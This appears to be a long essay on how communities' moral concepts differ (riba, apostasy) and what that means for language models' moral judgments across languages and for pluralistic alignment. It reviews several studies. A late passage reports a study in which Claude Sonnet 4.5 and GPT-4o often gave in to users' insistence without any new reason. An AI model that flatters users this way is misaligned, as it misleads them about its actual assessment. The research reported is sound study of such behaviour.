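Parties who agree on rules for different reasons may not discover how much they disagree until a case comes up in which those reasons lead to different conclusions. Sometimes this happens while they are still writing the rules.

The General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration on 10 December 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions, including Saudi Arabia's. Article 18 gives everyone the right to freedom of thought, conscience and religion, including the freedom to change one's religion. The Saudi delegate, Jamil Baroody, had tried to get the clause about changing religion removed. Most classical Muslim jurists treated leaving Islam as a grave crime, so a government that followed them could promise freedom of religion only if the phrase didn't cover apostasy. A liberal would say that somebody who may not leave a religion has no freedom of religion.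 Both sides could read the general phrase in their own way until the added clause made the difference explicit.

Baroody wanted to delete the clause and keep the rest of the article, which suggests that he would have accepted the vaguer text. That change might still not have won his country's vote, since he also objected to the article on marriage. Pakistan's foreign minister, Muhammad Zafrulla Khan, defended the clause and quoted the Qur'anic verse that whoever wishes may believe and whoever wishes may disbelieve. As with bank interest, Muslims disagreed with each other as well as with non-Muslims.

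When the United Nations turned these rights into a treaty in 1966, governments chose vaguer wording, the freedom "to have or to adopt" a religion of one's choice. Countries that disagreed about apostasy could each accept this because it left open whether people had a right to replace one religion with another. In 1993, the committee of experts that monitors the treaty said that the phrase includes that right.

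Murabaha can break down in the same way when a customer stops paying. In *Shamil Bank of Bahrain v Beximco Pharmaceuticals* (2004), Bangladeshi companies that owed money under such contracts argued in an English court that the contracts were really loans at interest and therefore void under Islamic law. Both sides had agreed that English law would govern the contracts, "subject to the principles of the Glorious Sharia'a", without specifying which principles. The Court of Appeal held that only English law applied, partly because principles so general and disputed can't govern a contract. The companies therefore had to pay, and the court didn't need to decide what riba is.

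Contracts can deal with some of these cases in advance. Many Islamic banks have customers promise to give a set sum to charity if they pay late. This deters late payment, and because the bank doesn't keep the money, most of its jurists don't count the payment as riba. The bank and its jurists can write this clause without agreeing on whether the customer has bought a house or borrowed the money to buy one.

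## Whose moral concepts language models use

A customer who wants to know whether murabaha is really a sale can ask a language model instead of a jurist or a regulator. She might get different answers in Arabic and English. Knowing where a model's moral concepts come from helps explain why.

### Learning from text and ratings

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they train it to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. To predict how a jurist will finish the sentence "this trade is riba because", the model has to learn something about how jurists use the word, mostly from examples. In post-training, developers train it on sample instructions with good answers, and then on ratings of its own answers, so that it more often gives answers the raters prefer.

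Pretraining text comes from many communities, but in very unequal amounts. Most leading models are trained mainly on English, so their training data probably contains far more about interest than about riba. In post-training, one company's instructions and ratings affect how the model answers everybody, whatever their language.

There are two main hypotheses about what happens when the user changes language. One is that the model's concepts change too. It would then resemble MacIntyre's bilingual speaker in Ireland, who commits himself to different things when he says "Doire Columcille" and "Londonderry". The other is that the model has one set of concepts and only expresses them differently, like a banker who has memorised an Arabic word for each of his own concepts. These hypotheses are hard to test because a model may be bad at a language. If it misreads a story in Hindi, it will give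 odd verdicts whichever hypothesis is true.

### Verdicts in six languages

*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025), since updated with newer models, tests how 13 models judge moral cases in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The models are open-weight, so anyone can download them, and have between 2 and 70 billion parameters. Two of the four benchmarks came from English speakers and one from Chinese speakers, and the researchers translated these three into the other languages. For the fourth, people had judged dilemmas separately in each language, so the researchers could compare the models with each community's majority verdicts.

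If working in Hindi gave a model Hindi speakers' concepts, it would match their verdicts about as well as it matches English speakers' verdicts in English. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the scores were 0.75 for English, 0.63 for Spanish, 0.62 for Chinese, 0.57 for Russian, 0.47 for Arabic and 0.32 for Hindi. Even on the Chinese benchmark, the highest score was for Russian, at 0.51, with English, Chinese and Spanish close behind.

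The Hindi score is so low that it may have little to do with morality. If two answers are right equally often, a model that always gives the same one will score 0.33 on this measure. The models also had to reply in a strict format, and in one example Farid and colleagues reproduce, the Hindi reply contained no readable verdict. In the Qwen3.5 family, Arabic and Hindi scores rose much more with model size than English scores did, which suggests that the small models read those languages badly. The Gemma 4 family doesn't fit this explanation, because its largest model did worse in Arabic and Hindi than some of its smaller ones.

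Another of their examples also looks more like a mistake than a different concept. Someone stops exercising with a trainer because the trainer is taking a break after overworking. In four languages, the model accepted this excuse as reasonable. In Arabic, it rejected the excuse on the grounds that the trainer could no longer train effectively and continuing with her would be pointless, but those are good reasons to stop.

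### The reasons models give

The models' explanations seemed to vary less than their verdicts. Farid and colleagues took explanations from Qwen3.5-27B, the model with the best average score, and used another model, Llama-3.3-70B, to rate how much each explanation relied on ten ethical theories. Utilitarian reasoning had the largest share in every language except Hindi, at 38 to 56 per cent of the total. In Hindi, reasoning from duties had the largest share, at 38 per cent. Appeals to God's commands made up no more than 3 per cent in any language, including Arabic.

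The prompts produced some of this agreement. One of the four benchmarks has separate parts for particular ethical theories, and the prompt for the utilitarian part tells the model that it is an expert in utilitarian ethics and should choose by overall welfare. Explanations written in response to that prompt will be utilitarian in any language. The ratings are also uncertain. An expert checked Llama's ratings of only 40 explanations, 20 in English and 20 in Hindi, and Llama's average error was twice as large in Hindi.

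Farid and colleagues also looked for the values behind the verdicts. They used a dictionary that links English words to Haidt's five moral domains, such as care and loyalty, and translated it into the other five languages. Words about care went with more permissive verdicts in four of the six languages. But using a translated dictionary assumes that the Arabic counterpart of an English moral word signals the same value, which is part of what the study set out to discover. To avoid this problem, they ran a second analysis using questionnaires that people had answered in their own languages. In that analysis, care did not predict the models' choices in any of the six languages, and no value predicted them in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi. With 194 dilemmas per language, the researchers could have missed moderate effects, but they found no sign that the models had picked up each community's values.

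The researchers then traced phrases in answers from another model, OLMo-2-32B, to its public training text. Among sources with a web address, about 97 per cent for English answers were in English, and 89 per cent for Chinese answers were in Chinese. Only about 3 per cent of the text in the English answers matched a source word for word. Farid and colleagues conclude that models can form similar moral ideas from different communities' writing. They may be right, but they studied the ideas in Qwen and the sources in OLMo, so they haven't shown both in one model.

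### Reading in one language and reasoning in another

A model might judge a story differently in English and Chinese because it reads the story differently or because it reasons about it differently. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, separated these causes by also giving models English stories with instructions to reason in Chinese, and the reverse. They used 847 stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese benchmark. In one story, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. One model condemned the parents in English and defended them in Chinese.

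Nine models completed all four combinations of story language and reasoning language. On the Reddit stories, changing the reasoning language moved the share of guilty verdicts by an average of 7.2 percentage points, while changing the story's language moved it by 3.5. But the two changes reversed similar numbers of individual verdicts, and on the Chinese stories, changing the story's language reversed more verdicts for four of the models. Changing the story's language must have made some verdicts harsher and others more lenient, so its effects on the overall share partly cancelled out. Reasoning in Chinese had a more consistent effect and tended to make models more lenient.

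Li and colleagues estimated how much considerations such as care and loyalty affected each model's verdicts. The order of importance changed little between the language combinations (the average rank correlation was 0.88, where 1 means the same order). They conclude that the models apply the same priorities more leniently in Chinese, which supports the hypothesis of one shared set of concepts. Bilingual people also judge some dilemmas differently in a foreign language, and we wouldn't normally say that their concepts change when they switch languages.

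The instructions may account for part of the effect, because they told the model it was a native Chinese speaker and also told it to think in Chinese. The list of considerations was also short and fixed in advance. One item, respect for authority, predicted verdicts better after the researchers split it into duties to family and duties to institutions, a distinction they took from Confucian ethics. A longer list might have revealed more differences of this kind.

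### More recent models

In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) studied eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 sol, which are much closer to the current frontier. They collected 1.1 million replies about up to 105 short stories in English, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and French. This gave them 48 profiles to compare, each showing how one model judged every story in one language.

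The choice of model mattered somewhat more than the choice of language. Profiles of the same model in different languages had an average correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.81 for different models in the same language. On a scale from 0 to 1, judgments of a story differed by an average of 0.10 between languages and 0.15 between models.

Huang and colleagues got a more striking result by first subtracting each story's average across all eight models in the same language. They then looked for the closest match to each profile among the other 47. Five of those 47 belong to the same model, so guessing would match about five of the 48 profiles to the right model (48 × 5/47). The closest match came from the right model for 39 profiles when the models chose between lettered statements and for 15 when they answered in a free sentence. But the subtraction also removes any effect that a language has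 on every model, so the test would not detect it if all eight became more respectful of authority in Japanese. The plain correlations are therefore better evidence that models keep their concepts when the language changes.

The study also found that researchers can mistake a grammatical difference between languages for a moral one if they count only the opening "yes" or "no" of a model's replies. In Japanese, for example, answering "yes" to "Do you not agree?" can mean "that's right, I don't". When read by a fixed rule, the model's opening "yes" or "no" conflicted with the rest of its sentence in 31 per cent of replies to negative questions, compared with 3 per cent of replies to plain questions.

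All three studies rely heavily on translated stories, which are likely to make moral concepts look more widely shared than they are. *MET* (2026) criticises multilingual moral benchmarks for translating items directly without adapting the culture-specific ones. A story about someone who kicks a dog makes sense in every language, but an English reader might not see the moral question in a story about trading two measures of dates for one. The dilemmas that Farid and colleagues took from each language community avoid this problem, and the models matched Arabic and Hindi speakers poorly on them.

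### Moral categories inside a model

Researchers can also look for moral concepts in a model's internal workings. Each layer of a model produces an embedding of the sentence being processed. If the embeddings of sentences about cruelty differ consistently from those of other sentences, researchers can find a direction that separates the two groups and use it to build a detector, called a probe, for cruelty in new text.

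Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for the five categories of Haidt's Moral Foundations Theory (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) in seven open models, before and after post-training. They found the direction for care, for example, by subtracting the model's average representation of other stories from its average representation of stories about care. They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by category. All five directions worked in all seven models after pretraining alone, though some may have worked only weakly. The researchers report only that, for every direction, using it would identify the right one of two posts more than 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

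These directions existed before post-training, which then changed them. It made care easier to separate in one Llama model but all five categories harder to separate in Qwen2.5-7B. Different developers' training can therefore have opposite effects on the same distinction.

To test whether the directions affect a model's behavior, Yu and colleagues added them to the model's internal numbers while it answered a moral questionnaire. Adding the care direction raised the model's scores for care, and subtracting it lowered them. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and category, the answers changed roughly in proportion to the amount added. This is good evidence that the models use these distinctions when they answer.

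In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes for liberty and the other five moral categories on three small open models. Each probe learned to tell 32 moral sentences from 32 neutral ones matched in topic and structure. In the smallest model, the average similarity between the six probes' directions was 0.26, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. For six non-moral distinctions, such as tense, it was 0.01. The moral categories therefore share something, but it may be emotional charge rather than morality. This pattern appeared within the first 5,000 steps of pretraining, long before any developer would collect ratings.

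Both studies used categories chosen in advance. A probe trained to detect loyalty can't reveal other concepts, so the results can't show whether a model has concepts outside the theory, such as riba.

Reblitz-Richardson tried to avoid this limitation by using a program to group the model's representations of moral sentences without labels. The groups barely matched the theory's categories, scoring 0.03 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. The model can evidently distinguish these categories without organising its representations around them. But the sentences had been written to illustrate the theory's six categories, so the grouping couldn't reveal much about other categories.

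The theory also predicts that care, fairness and liberty will form one cluster and loyalty, authority and sanctity another. Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of these clusters, but the test was too weak to settle the question. There are only ten ways to divide six categories into two groups of three, so even a perfect result would occur by chance one time in ten.

Because both studies used English text, they don't show whether the categories change when a model works in Arabic.

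### Giving models value surveys

Sociologists use international surveys to place countries on a map of cultural values. One axis runs from concern with survival to self-expression, and the other from traditional to secular values. Researchers gave the same questions to several GPT models and found that their answers put them near English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

Such a result means little if the model's answers depend on trivial features of the wording. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) argues that a model's answers shouldn't change drastically when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) cites earlier work in which small changes in phrasing shifted answers by more than the differences between preferences.

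Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked 12 models ten questions from these surveys, using 30 prompts that differed in tone (neutral, friendly or combative) and in how they described the respondent. For each model and question, they added the spread of answers across repeated runs to the spread across prompts, then divided the total by the spread between models. If a model's answers have a spread of 0.4 across runs and 0.8 across prompts, and the models' average answers have a spread of 1, the ratio is 1.2, so the noise is larger than the typical difference between models.

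The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 model-question pairs (42 per cent). For GPT-4o, it was above 1 on six of the ten questions. Changing only the tone moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, which is comparable to the distance between countries.

A high ratio means that the survey can't reliably distinguish the models from one another, but they might still share a position. If they all had nearly the same values, the spread between them would be small and the ratio high. Two models refused too many questions for the researchers to place them, but the other ten, including four from Chinese developers, all fell in the self-expressive half of the map. The surveys therefore give some support to the claim that these models lean towards Western values, but not to finer claims, such as that one model's values are closer to Sweden's than another's.

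*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický 2026) used a similar survey in three languages to compare models with people in five countries. The models' apparent similarity to people depended on whether the model reasoned before answering and on how the researcher sampled its answers. Libovický also compared how answers to different questions were related. For example, people who say that God is very important in their lives may also be more likely to reject abortion. A model could match a country's average answer to both questions without reproducing that link. A meaning holist would then doubt that the model had the community's concepts.

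Models seem to answer more consistently when the question describes a concrete situation. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), scores on a values questionnaire varied by 9.3 per cent across five versions of the prompt, while decisions in described situations varied by 2.5 per cent. This is one reason to give the studies of moral verdicts more weight than the surveys.

### Which hypothesis fits better

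The evidence favours the hypothesis that models have one set of concepts and express it differently across languages, at least for widely shared concerns such as harm and fairness. A model's priorities seem to change less between languages than its harshness does. Most of the evidence comes from open models weaker than the current frontier, or from models released in 2025. Huang and colleagues extend the evidence to stronger models, but they didn't test Arabic or Hindi, where Farid and colleagues found the worst agreement. Stronger models may read those languages better, and may also have learned more of what is distinctive in the concepts of people who speak them.

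It is less clear that the shared set belongs to English speakers. The surveys and the higher agreement with English speakers' verdicts suggest that it does, but models also read English best, which may explain the agreement. A verdict also shows only which standard a model applies when nobody specifies one. A model that disagrees with Hindi speakers' verdicts may still be able to predict them, just as the sociologist can predict what her parishioners will call chaste without agreeing.

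A test with riba would separate these possibilities better than another translated story. Researchers could ask a frontier model, in Arabic and in English, how a Hanafi and a Shafi'i jurist would each classify a trade of two eggs for one, then ask about cases that no textbook discusses. If the model did equally well in both languages, it would probably be using one concept of riba in both. If it did well only in Arabic, but could follow equally complicated rules about other subjects in English, that would be evidence that its concepts depend on the language.

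## Aligning AI systems with communities whose concepts differ

Suppose an AI assistant manages a Muslim customer's savings and learns what she wants from her choices. She turns down an account that pays 4 per cent interest and leaves her money in one that pays nothing. The assistant might be able to define riba (usury or interest, which Islam forbids), but if it doesn't apply the concept here, it may infer that she doesn't care much about making money and stop looking for better returns. But she would welcome a return that wasn't riba. The assistant gets her values wrong because it describes her choice with the wrong concept.

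AI alignment means making an AI system act according to the intentions or values of the people it serves. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) argues that this depends on concept alignment, or getting the system and the people to represent a situation with the same concepts.

### Learning values from behaviour

Their argument concerns inverse reinforcement learning, a method in which a system watches someone act and works out which goals would make those actions sensible. The system starts with a description of the task: the possible situations, the actions available in each, and the chance that an action leads from one situation to another (written T). The person's values appear as a reward function, R, which gives a number to each outcome. After seeing a series of actions, ζ, the system applies Bayes' rule:

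P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) × P(R)

P(R) is the probability the system assigned to those values beforehand. P(ζ | R) is the probability that the person would act this way if she had those values and planned well. The standard method assumes she knows T when it calculates P(ζ | R).

Rane and colleagues drop this assumption. People simplify the situations they are in, and they plan with their own version of the task, T̃. The system should therefore infer the values and the version together:

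P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

In one example, Alice wants a cup of coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building. The building is unlocked, but she thinks it is locked, so she goes to the restaurant.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how much the joint method can change the conclusion. Suppose an observer sees Alice make three trips. On two, the only bakery is in the courtyard, and she goes to the restaurant. On the third, there is a bakery on the open street, and she goes to it. Suppose also that people who think they can reach both places choose the one they prefer 95 per cent of the time, and that people who think they can't reach the bakery choose the restaurant 95 per cent of the time.

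| Alice prefers | She knows the building is unlocked | Probability of these three trips |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | yes | 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.002 |
| Bakery | no | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.857 |
| Restaurant | yes | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.045 |
| Restaurant | no | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.045 |

An observer who assumes that Alice knows about the building compares only the two "yes" rows and becomes 95 per cent sure that she prefers the restaurant. An observer who starts by treating all four rows as equally likely becomes about 90 per cent sure that she prefers the bakery.

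Rane and colleagues found the same reversal in simulated mazes, where some walkers didn't realise they could pass through gaps in the blocks. In the hardest scenario, the walker reached its preferred goal in only one maze out of three. The standard method inferred the wrong goal with high confidence, while the joint method inferred the right one.

They also give an upper limit on how much a system can lose by ignoring the person's version of the task:

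loss ≤ γ × R_max ÷ (1 − γ)² × (largest mismatch between T and T̃)

Here γ is the weight given to future rewards, between 0 and 1, and R_max is the size of the largest reward. If R_max is 1 and the mismatch is 0.1, the limit is 9 when γ is 0.9 and 990 when γ is 0.99. But when R_max is 1 and γ is 0.99, the total rewards from any two ways of acting can differ by at most 200, so every possible loss is below the limit of 990. The mazes are better evidence that the losses happen.

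The researchers then showed 100 people the same routes and asked which goal each walker preferred. In three scenarios 98 or 99 per cent answered correctly, and in the hardest one 70 per cent did. People's answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint method's and 0.76 with the standard method's, though each figure rests on only four scenarios. The instructions had warned participants that walkers might not notice the gaps. So the experiment shows that people can allow for someone else's view of a situation once they know how it might differ from theirs, but not how often they would do so unprompted.

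### Where the formal model stops

Alice's version of the town lacks something that the observer's version includes, but the mathematics also covers people who expect things the observer doesn't. If a Zande man stays at home because the oracle has warned him of witchcraft on the road, his T̃ includes the witchcraft, and a system that left it out might infer that he dislikes travelling.

Riba fits less well. The saver and a London banker can expect the same payments on the same days and still classify them differently. This difference belongs in R, and the system can learn only an R that its vocabulary can express. If the vocabulary contains "interest" but not "riba", the system will learn that the saver dislikes interest, but will treat her trading two measures of dates for one as acceptable.

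Many combinations of R and T̃ can also explain the same behaviour. Davidson's interpreter has the same difficulty with meanings and beliefs. Rane and colleagues avoided most of this problem by allowing only two versions of each maze, which they specified by hand. They acknowledge that real situations have countless more features.

Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, make the general case for aligning AI systems' concepts with people's before aligning their values. One of their examples is a young child who thinks that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching an adult pour the same amount into both. The child and the adult may find it hard to agree on a fair way to share the juice, even if both want equal shares.

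Some tasks don't require an AI system to understand a community's concepts. Just as a bank can sell murabaha contracts without knowing much about riba, an AI assistant could recommend products from a list that a jurist has approved. It would need to understand riba when a bank invented a product that wasn't on the list.

### What an average rating hides

Developers more often learn people's values from ratings than from observing their behavior. Suppose a company wants to offer the same AI tutor in two towns, Upton and Downley. It asks residents to rate, from 0 to 10, how disrespectful it is for a pupil to correct a teacher in front of the class. The average is 8 in Upton and 2 in Downley, and the company trains the tutor on the overall average, 5.

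The towns may have different concepts of disrespect. In Upton, it might mean failing to defer to someone of higher standing. In Downley, it might mean treating someone's views as not worth hearing, which a pupil who listens to a teacher and then corrects them has not done. Alternatively, both towns might think disrespect is failing to show people the consideration they are due, and that correcting a teacher in public is a clear example. They would then differ only over how much disrespect matters, and someone who thinks it trivial may well give the act a low score.

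The company can find out more by asking about a second act, a teacher who ignores a pupil's question.

| Act | Upton and Downley, if their concepts differ | Upton and Downley, if they differ over how bad disrespect is |
|---|---|---|
| A pupil corrects a teacher in class | 8 and 2 | 8 and 2 |
| A teacher ignores a pupil's question | 2 and 8 | 8 and 2 |

The overall average is 5 under every explanation, so a tutor trained on averages would always treat both acts as moderately disrespectful. The separate ratings of the second act show which explanation is right. If the concepts differ, the tutor can invite corrections in Downley but should never ignore a question there. If only the seriousness differs, neither act calls for much caution there.

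Using a varied set of cases is safer than asking people directly whether an act is disrespectful and then how bad it is. Disrespect is a thick concept, and some people in Downley may refuse to apply the word to an act simply because they see nothing wrong with it.

### Presenting, adopting or matching views

Pluralistic alignment aims to make AI systems serve several groups with differing values instead of an average of those values. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues set out three versions of it in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). In their survey of the field, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), Wu and Bodhwani keep the three versions and ask what evidence each needs.

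In Overton pluralism, the system presents the range of views people hold on a question. This works well if everyone is answering the same question. But if the towns' concepts differ, a tutor that reports "some people find this disrespectful and others don't" makes Upton and Downley sound as if they disagree about the pupil, when they are applying different standards. The tutor would have to explain each standard, which requires both concepts.

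In steerable pluralism, the system adopts a view that somebody specifies, such as Downley's. It then needs only one community's concepts, but it has to use them fluently, and a label may not be enough for that. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model given a demographic label can rely on stereotypes instead of what members of the group prefer. A label such as "Sunni Muslim" also doesn't specify whether the model should follow the Hanafi or the Shafi'i jurists on eggs.

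A model that adopts a view must also apply it consistently. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, put nine frontier models in charge of three simulated dilemmas, such as whether to intervene in a chemical spill without a manager's approval. They wrote each dilemma in five ways that kept every morally relevant detail the same. In the most extreme case, rewording alone changed how often a model took a given action by 99 percentage points. The researchers chose dilemmas in which both options were defensible, so models may be more consistent in clear cases. Still, a model that reverses its verdict when only the wording changes isn't applying Downley's standard or any other.

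Under distributional pluralism, a system should give each answer as often as people in some population give it. If 30 per cent of a town's residents call an act disrespectful, the model should do so 30 per cent of the time. A model can match these figures without understanding why anyone answers as they do. It also misses differences that the survey question didn't capture, since two residents who both say "yes" may have different concepts of disrespect. This version suits a researcher who wants to simulate a survey. It works poorly for the saver, who wants to know whether her account pays riba and would instead get an answer drawn at random in proportion to Muslim opinion.

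Wu and Bodhwani add that anyone who calls an AI system pluralistic has to specify whose views count, whether those of a whole population, a country or region, or a smaller group. In their example, half the population chooses option A on a question 80 per cent of the time and the other half chooses it 20 per cent of the time. A model that swapped the two groups' answer rates would match the overall figure of 50 per cent exactly but get both groups badly wrong.

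Smaller groups don't fully solve this problem, because they also contain minorities and have fewer respondents. Of the 70 works in the survey, 29 specified both a version of pluralism and a group of people clearly enough for Wu and Bodhwani to classify them. Only four tested whether a model presents the full range of views, and all four did so for a whole population rather than for a country or a smaller group, such as Muslims, who disagree among themselves about bank interest.

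Researchers also use "values", "safety" and "fairness" in widely varying senses, according to *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026), a review of 281 papers on making language models behave in socially desirable ways. When the review's annotators labelled what a paper was trying to achieve, they most often chose "underspecified".

### Predicting what a community prefers

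*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tests how well 17 models can predict the preferences of 6,919 Reddit communities. Each model read a community's profile and a post, then picked which of about four comments the community's members would like best. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, chose correctly 40.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing. GPT-4o scored 38.6 per cent and Grok-4 37.3 per cent. Models did worse on communities with fewer subscribers.

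On another task, GPT-4o picked the right forum from a list 84 per cent of the time, given how the forum's members had divided their votes among several comments. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the tasks differ and GPT-4o had written the forum profiles. But they fit the pattern in structural matching, where finding the right region is easier than making fine distinctions within it.

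Low scores here are weak evidence that a model lacks a community's concepts, because people on Reddit upvote comments for being funny or early as well as for expressing what the forum believes. Reddit also publishes only the difference between upvotes and downvotes, so Lin and Wei had to estimate the underlying votes. Newer models may do better than those they tested. GPT-4o wrote each forum's profile by summarising the forum's values from its 50 most popular posts, so members with unpopular views had little chance of being represented.

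Surveys can leave out minorities too. In *LKValues*, Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026) wanted to train models on the values of Sri Lanka, a country of about 22 million people who speak mainly Sinhala and Tamil. They asked 205 people about 51 possible values, in Sinhala, Tamil and English, and kept the 40 that more than half endorsed. Even a perfectly random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about five percentage points at the 85 per cent confidence level they used.

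The researchers chose a simple majority because a stricter threshold might exclude values that vary between ethnic, religious and language groups. But a simple majority can include values that a whole group rejects. If a minority makes up 15 per cent of respondents and none of them endorse a value, the value still passes when 60 per cent of the other respondents endorse it (0.85 × 0.6 = 0.51). The researchers built their training examples only in English and Sinhala, so a model trained on them does not learn how Tamil speakers would express these values.

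### Categories and values in people's own terms

A community could object to the list of values as well as to how researchers count the answers. In *Ontology of Belief Diversity*, Fischella, van Liemt and Zhang (2024) of Google tried to involve communities earlier, when choosing the categories. They wanted a short classification of the world's belief systems for purposes such as checking whether a model treats some religions worse than others.

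The researchers' first version divided religions partly by how many gods they have. An internal committee objected that Hinduism and Buddhism each range from worshipping many deities to worshipping none. The second version had four groups: rationalism, empiricism, dharma and religion. Several communities disliked these labels, and it wasn't clear why Buddhism belonged under "dharma" while Christianity was "religion". A later revision pleased the Hindu group but confused some Buddhists. The researchers put "dharma" back, then removed it again after further feedback.

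The final version groups belief systems by whether their followers justify their beliefs mainly through perception, introspection or testimony. Hinduism comes under introspection, because its texts often leave the final judgment to the individual, while Christianity and Islam come under testimony. Ten volunteers from an employee group that promotes religious diversity and ten paid annotators sorted 120 religious terms. They agreed more often on these broad groups than on particular religions, partly because chance agreement is more likely with three groups to choose from than with many religions.

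Members' feedback clearly improved the classification, because they could spot mistakes that outsiders had made. But the final labels come from the standard list of sources of knowledge in academic philosophy, and the one label from an Indian language disappeared, as Asad would have expected. The members consulted were also colleagues at an American technology company, who may think about religion differently from a village priest. The researchers also call the Rohingya, an ethnic group, a sect of Islam, despite their own principle that nobody should classify beliefs by race or geography. A Rohingya volunteer would probably have caught this mistake.

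Another approach starts with individuals. In *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (2024), Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about how a model should answer difficult requests, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about abortion. The chatbot asked what each person would pay attention to in making a good choice, and summarised the answer as a short description of a value. Participants then judged whether one value was wiser than another in a given situation. The researchers recorded these judgments as arrows between values in what they call a moral graph. About 89 per cent of participants felt the process represented them well.

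A moral graph records much of the information that a rating loses. If an Upton resident said he looks at whether a pupil defers to the teacher, and a Downley resident said she looks at whether people listen to each other, the company would see that their concepts differ. Edelman and others have since argued more generally for "thick models of value", which record the reasons and social relations behind a choice as well as the choice itself. But the arrows in a moral graph depend on everyone meaning much the same thing by "wiser". That may be a safe assumption among 500 Americans, but it is less obviously safe between a Catholic parish, where a person may become wiser by accepting the Church's teaching, and people who think wisdom begins with questioning it. The chatbot also writes the descriptions, so its own concepts can replace those of the person it interviews unless that person notices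 and objects.

### Asking what a word means

An assistant that isn't sure what a user means by "disrespect" can ask. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) describes clarifying questions as a long-recognised remedy for ambiguity that remains rare in practice. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) starts from the usual way of deciding whether a question is worth asking, which is to estimate how much the answer would improve the result.

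This rule can work against minorities. Suppose good advice is worth 1 to a user and bad advice 0, and answering a question subtracts 0.1 for the time and annoyance. If half the tutor's users have Upton's concept and half have Downley's, guessing is worth 0.5 on average and asking is worth 0.9, so the tutor should ask. If 95 per cent have Upton's concept, guessing is worth 0.95 and the tutor shouldn't ask. The other 5 per cent get bad advice every time, and probably never learn that the tutor misunderstood them. A developer could reduce the problem by giving more weight to repeated failures with the same user.

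Users may also tell a model which answer they want. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that a user and a model may mean different things by "fairness", and that a model that gives in under pressure hides this difference. The model appears to respect the user's values, but it would have agreed as readily with someone who held the opposite view.

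One study tested how two models respond to pressure. In each of 198 invented conversations, a user made a contestable claim and then insisted on it without offering a new reason. For example, one user who planned to put his emergency savings into a single cryptocurrency told the model it was being too cautious. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view in 73 per cent of conversations, and GPT-4o in 81 per cent of a smaller set of 100. The study did not test whether asking users what they mean would help.

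Human coders then judged why each model had changed its position. They found a good reason, such as a new argument, in 18 per cent of Claude's revisions and 11 per cent of GPT-4o's. They classed 49 per cent of Claude's revisions and 62 per cent of GPT-4o's as giving in. The coders had to count unclear cases as giving in, so the true shares may be lower. In a third of the conversations the user's original claim was broadly correct, so moving towards it wasn't necessarily a fault. Both models gave in least on factual matters and most on personal and professional ones, where the user's values matter most.

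Flattery is harder to identify when the dispute is about a community's concept. The tutor should probably revise its advice if a user in Downley gives it new information, such as "Here, correcting a teacher isn't disrespectful," rather than only repeating that it is wrong. But she is one member of the community and may misreport how others use the word, just as a Muslim saver would be mistaken to assure a model that all jurists accept bank interest. The tutor can accept her account of what she means by "disrespectful" and still mention that some of her neighbours use the word differently.

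Vishwarupe and colleagues admit that their standard for a principled revision is open to dispute. Coders could count a revision as principled only if they quoted words from the reply that supported this judgment. The researchers note that this rule may be unfair to people who reason from experience or oral tradition. They suggest reporting scores under several standards, which would at least show readers how much the scores depend on the standard chosen.

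### Drafting statements for a group

A community whose members disagree could decide for itself what its AI system should do, perhaps with a model's help. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher. Members of a small group in Britain each wrote an opinion on a political question. The system drafted several statements for the whole group, predicted how each member would rank them, and picked one by a voting rule. The members criticised that statement, and the system drafted a new version. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and their opinions tended to move closer together.

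The system gave people with minority opinions a chance to object before the group settled on a text. But everyone may endorse the same statement and still read it differently. The residents of Upton and Downley would all sign "Pupils and teachers should treat each other with respect". To find out what they had agreed on, a mediator would have to ask them separately about the pupil who corrects the teacher and the teacher who ignores the question. If their answers differed, the group could add a sentence about each case, which would make the statement less elegant but allow the tutor to follow it.

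### Limits for everyone

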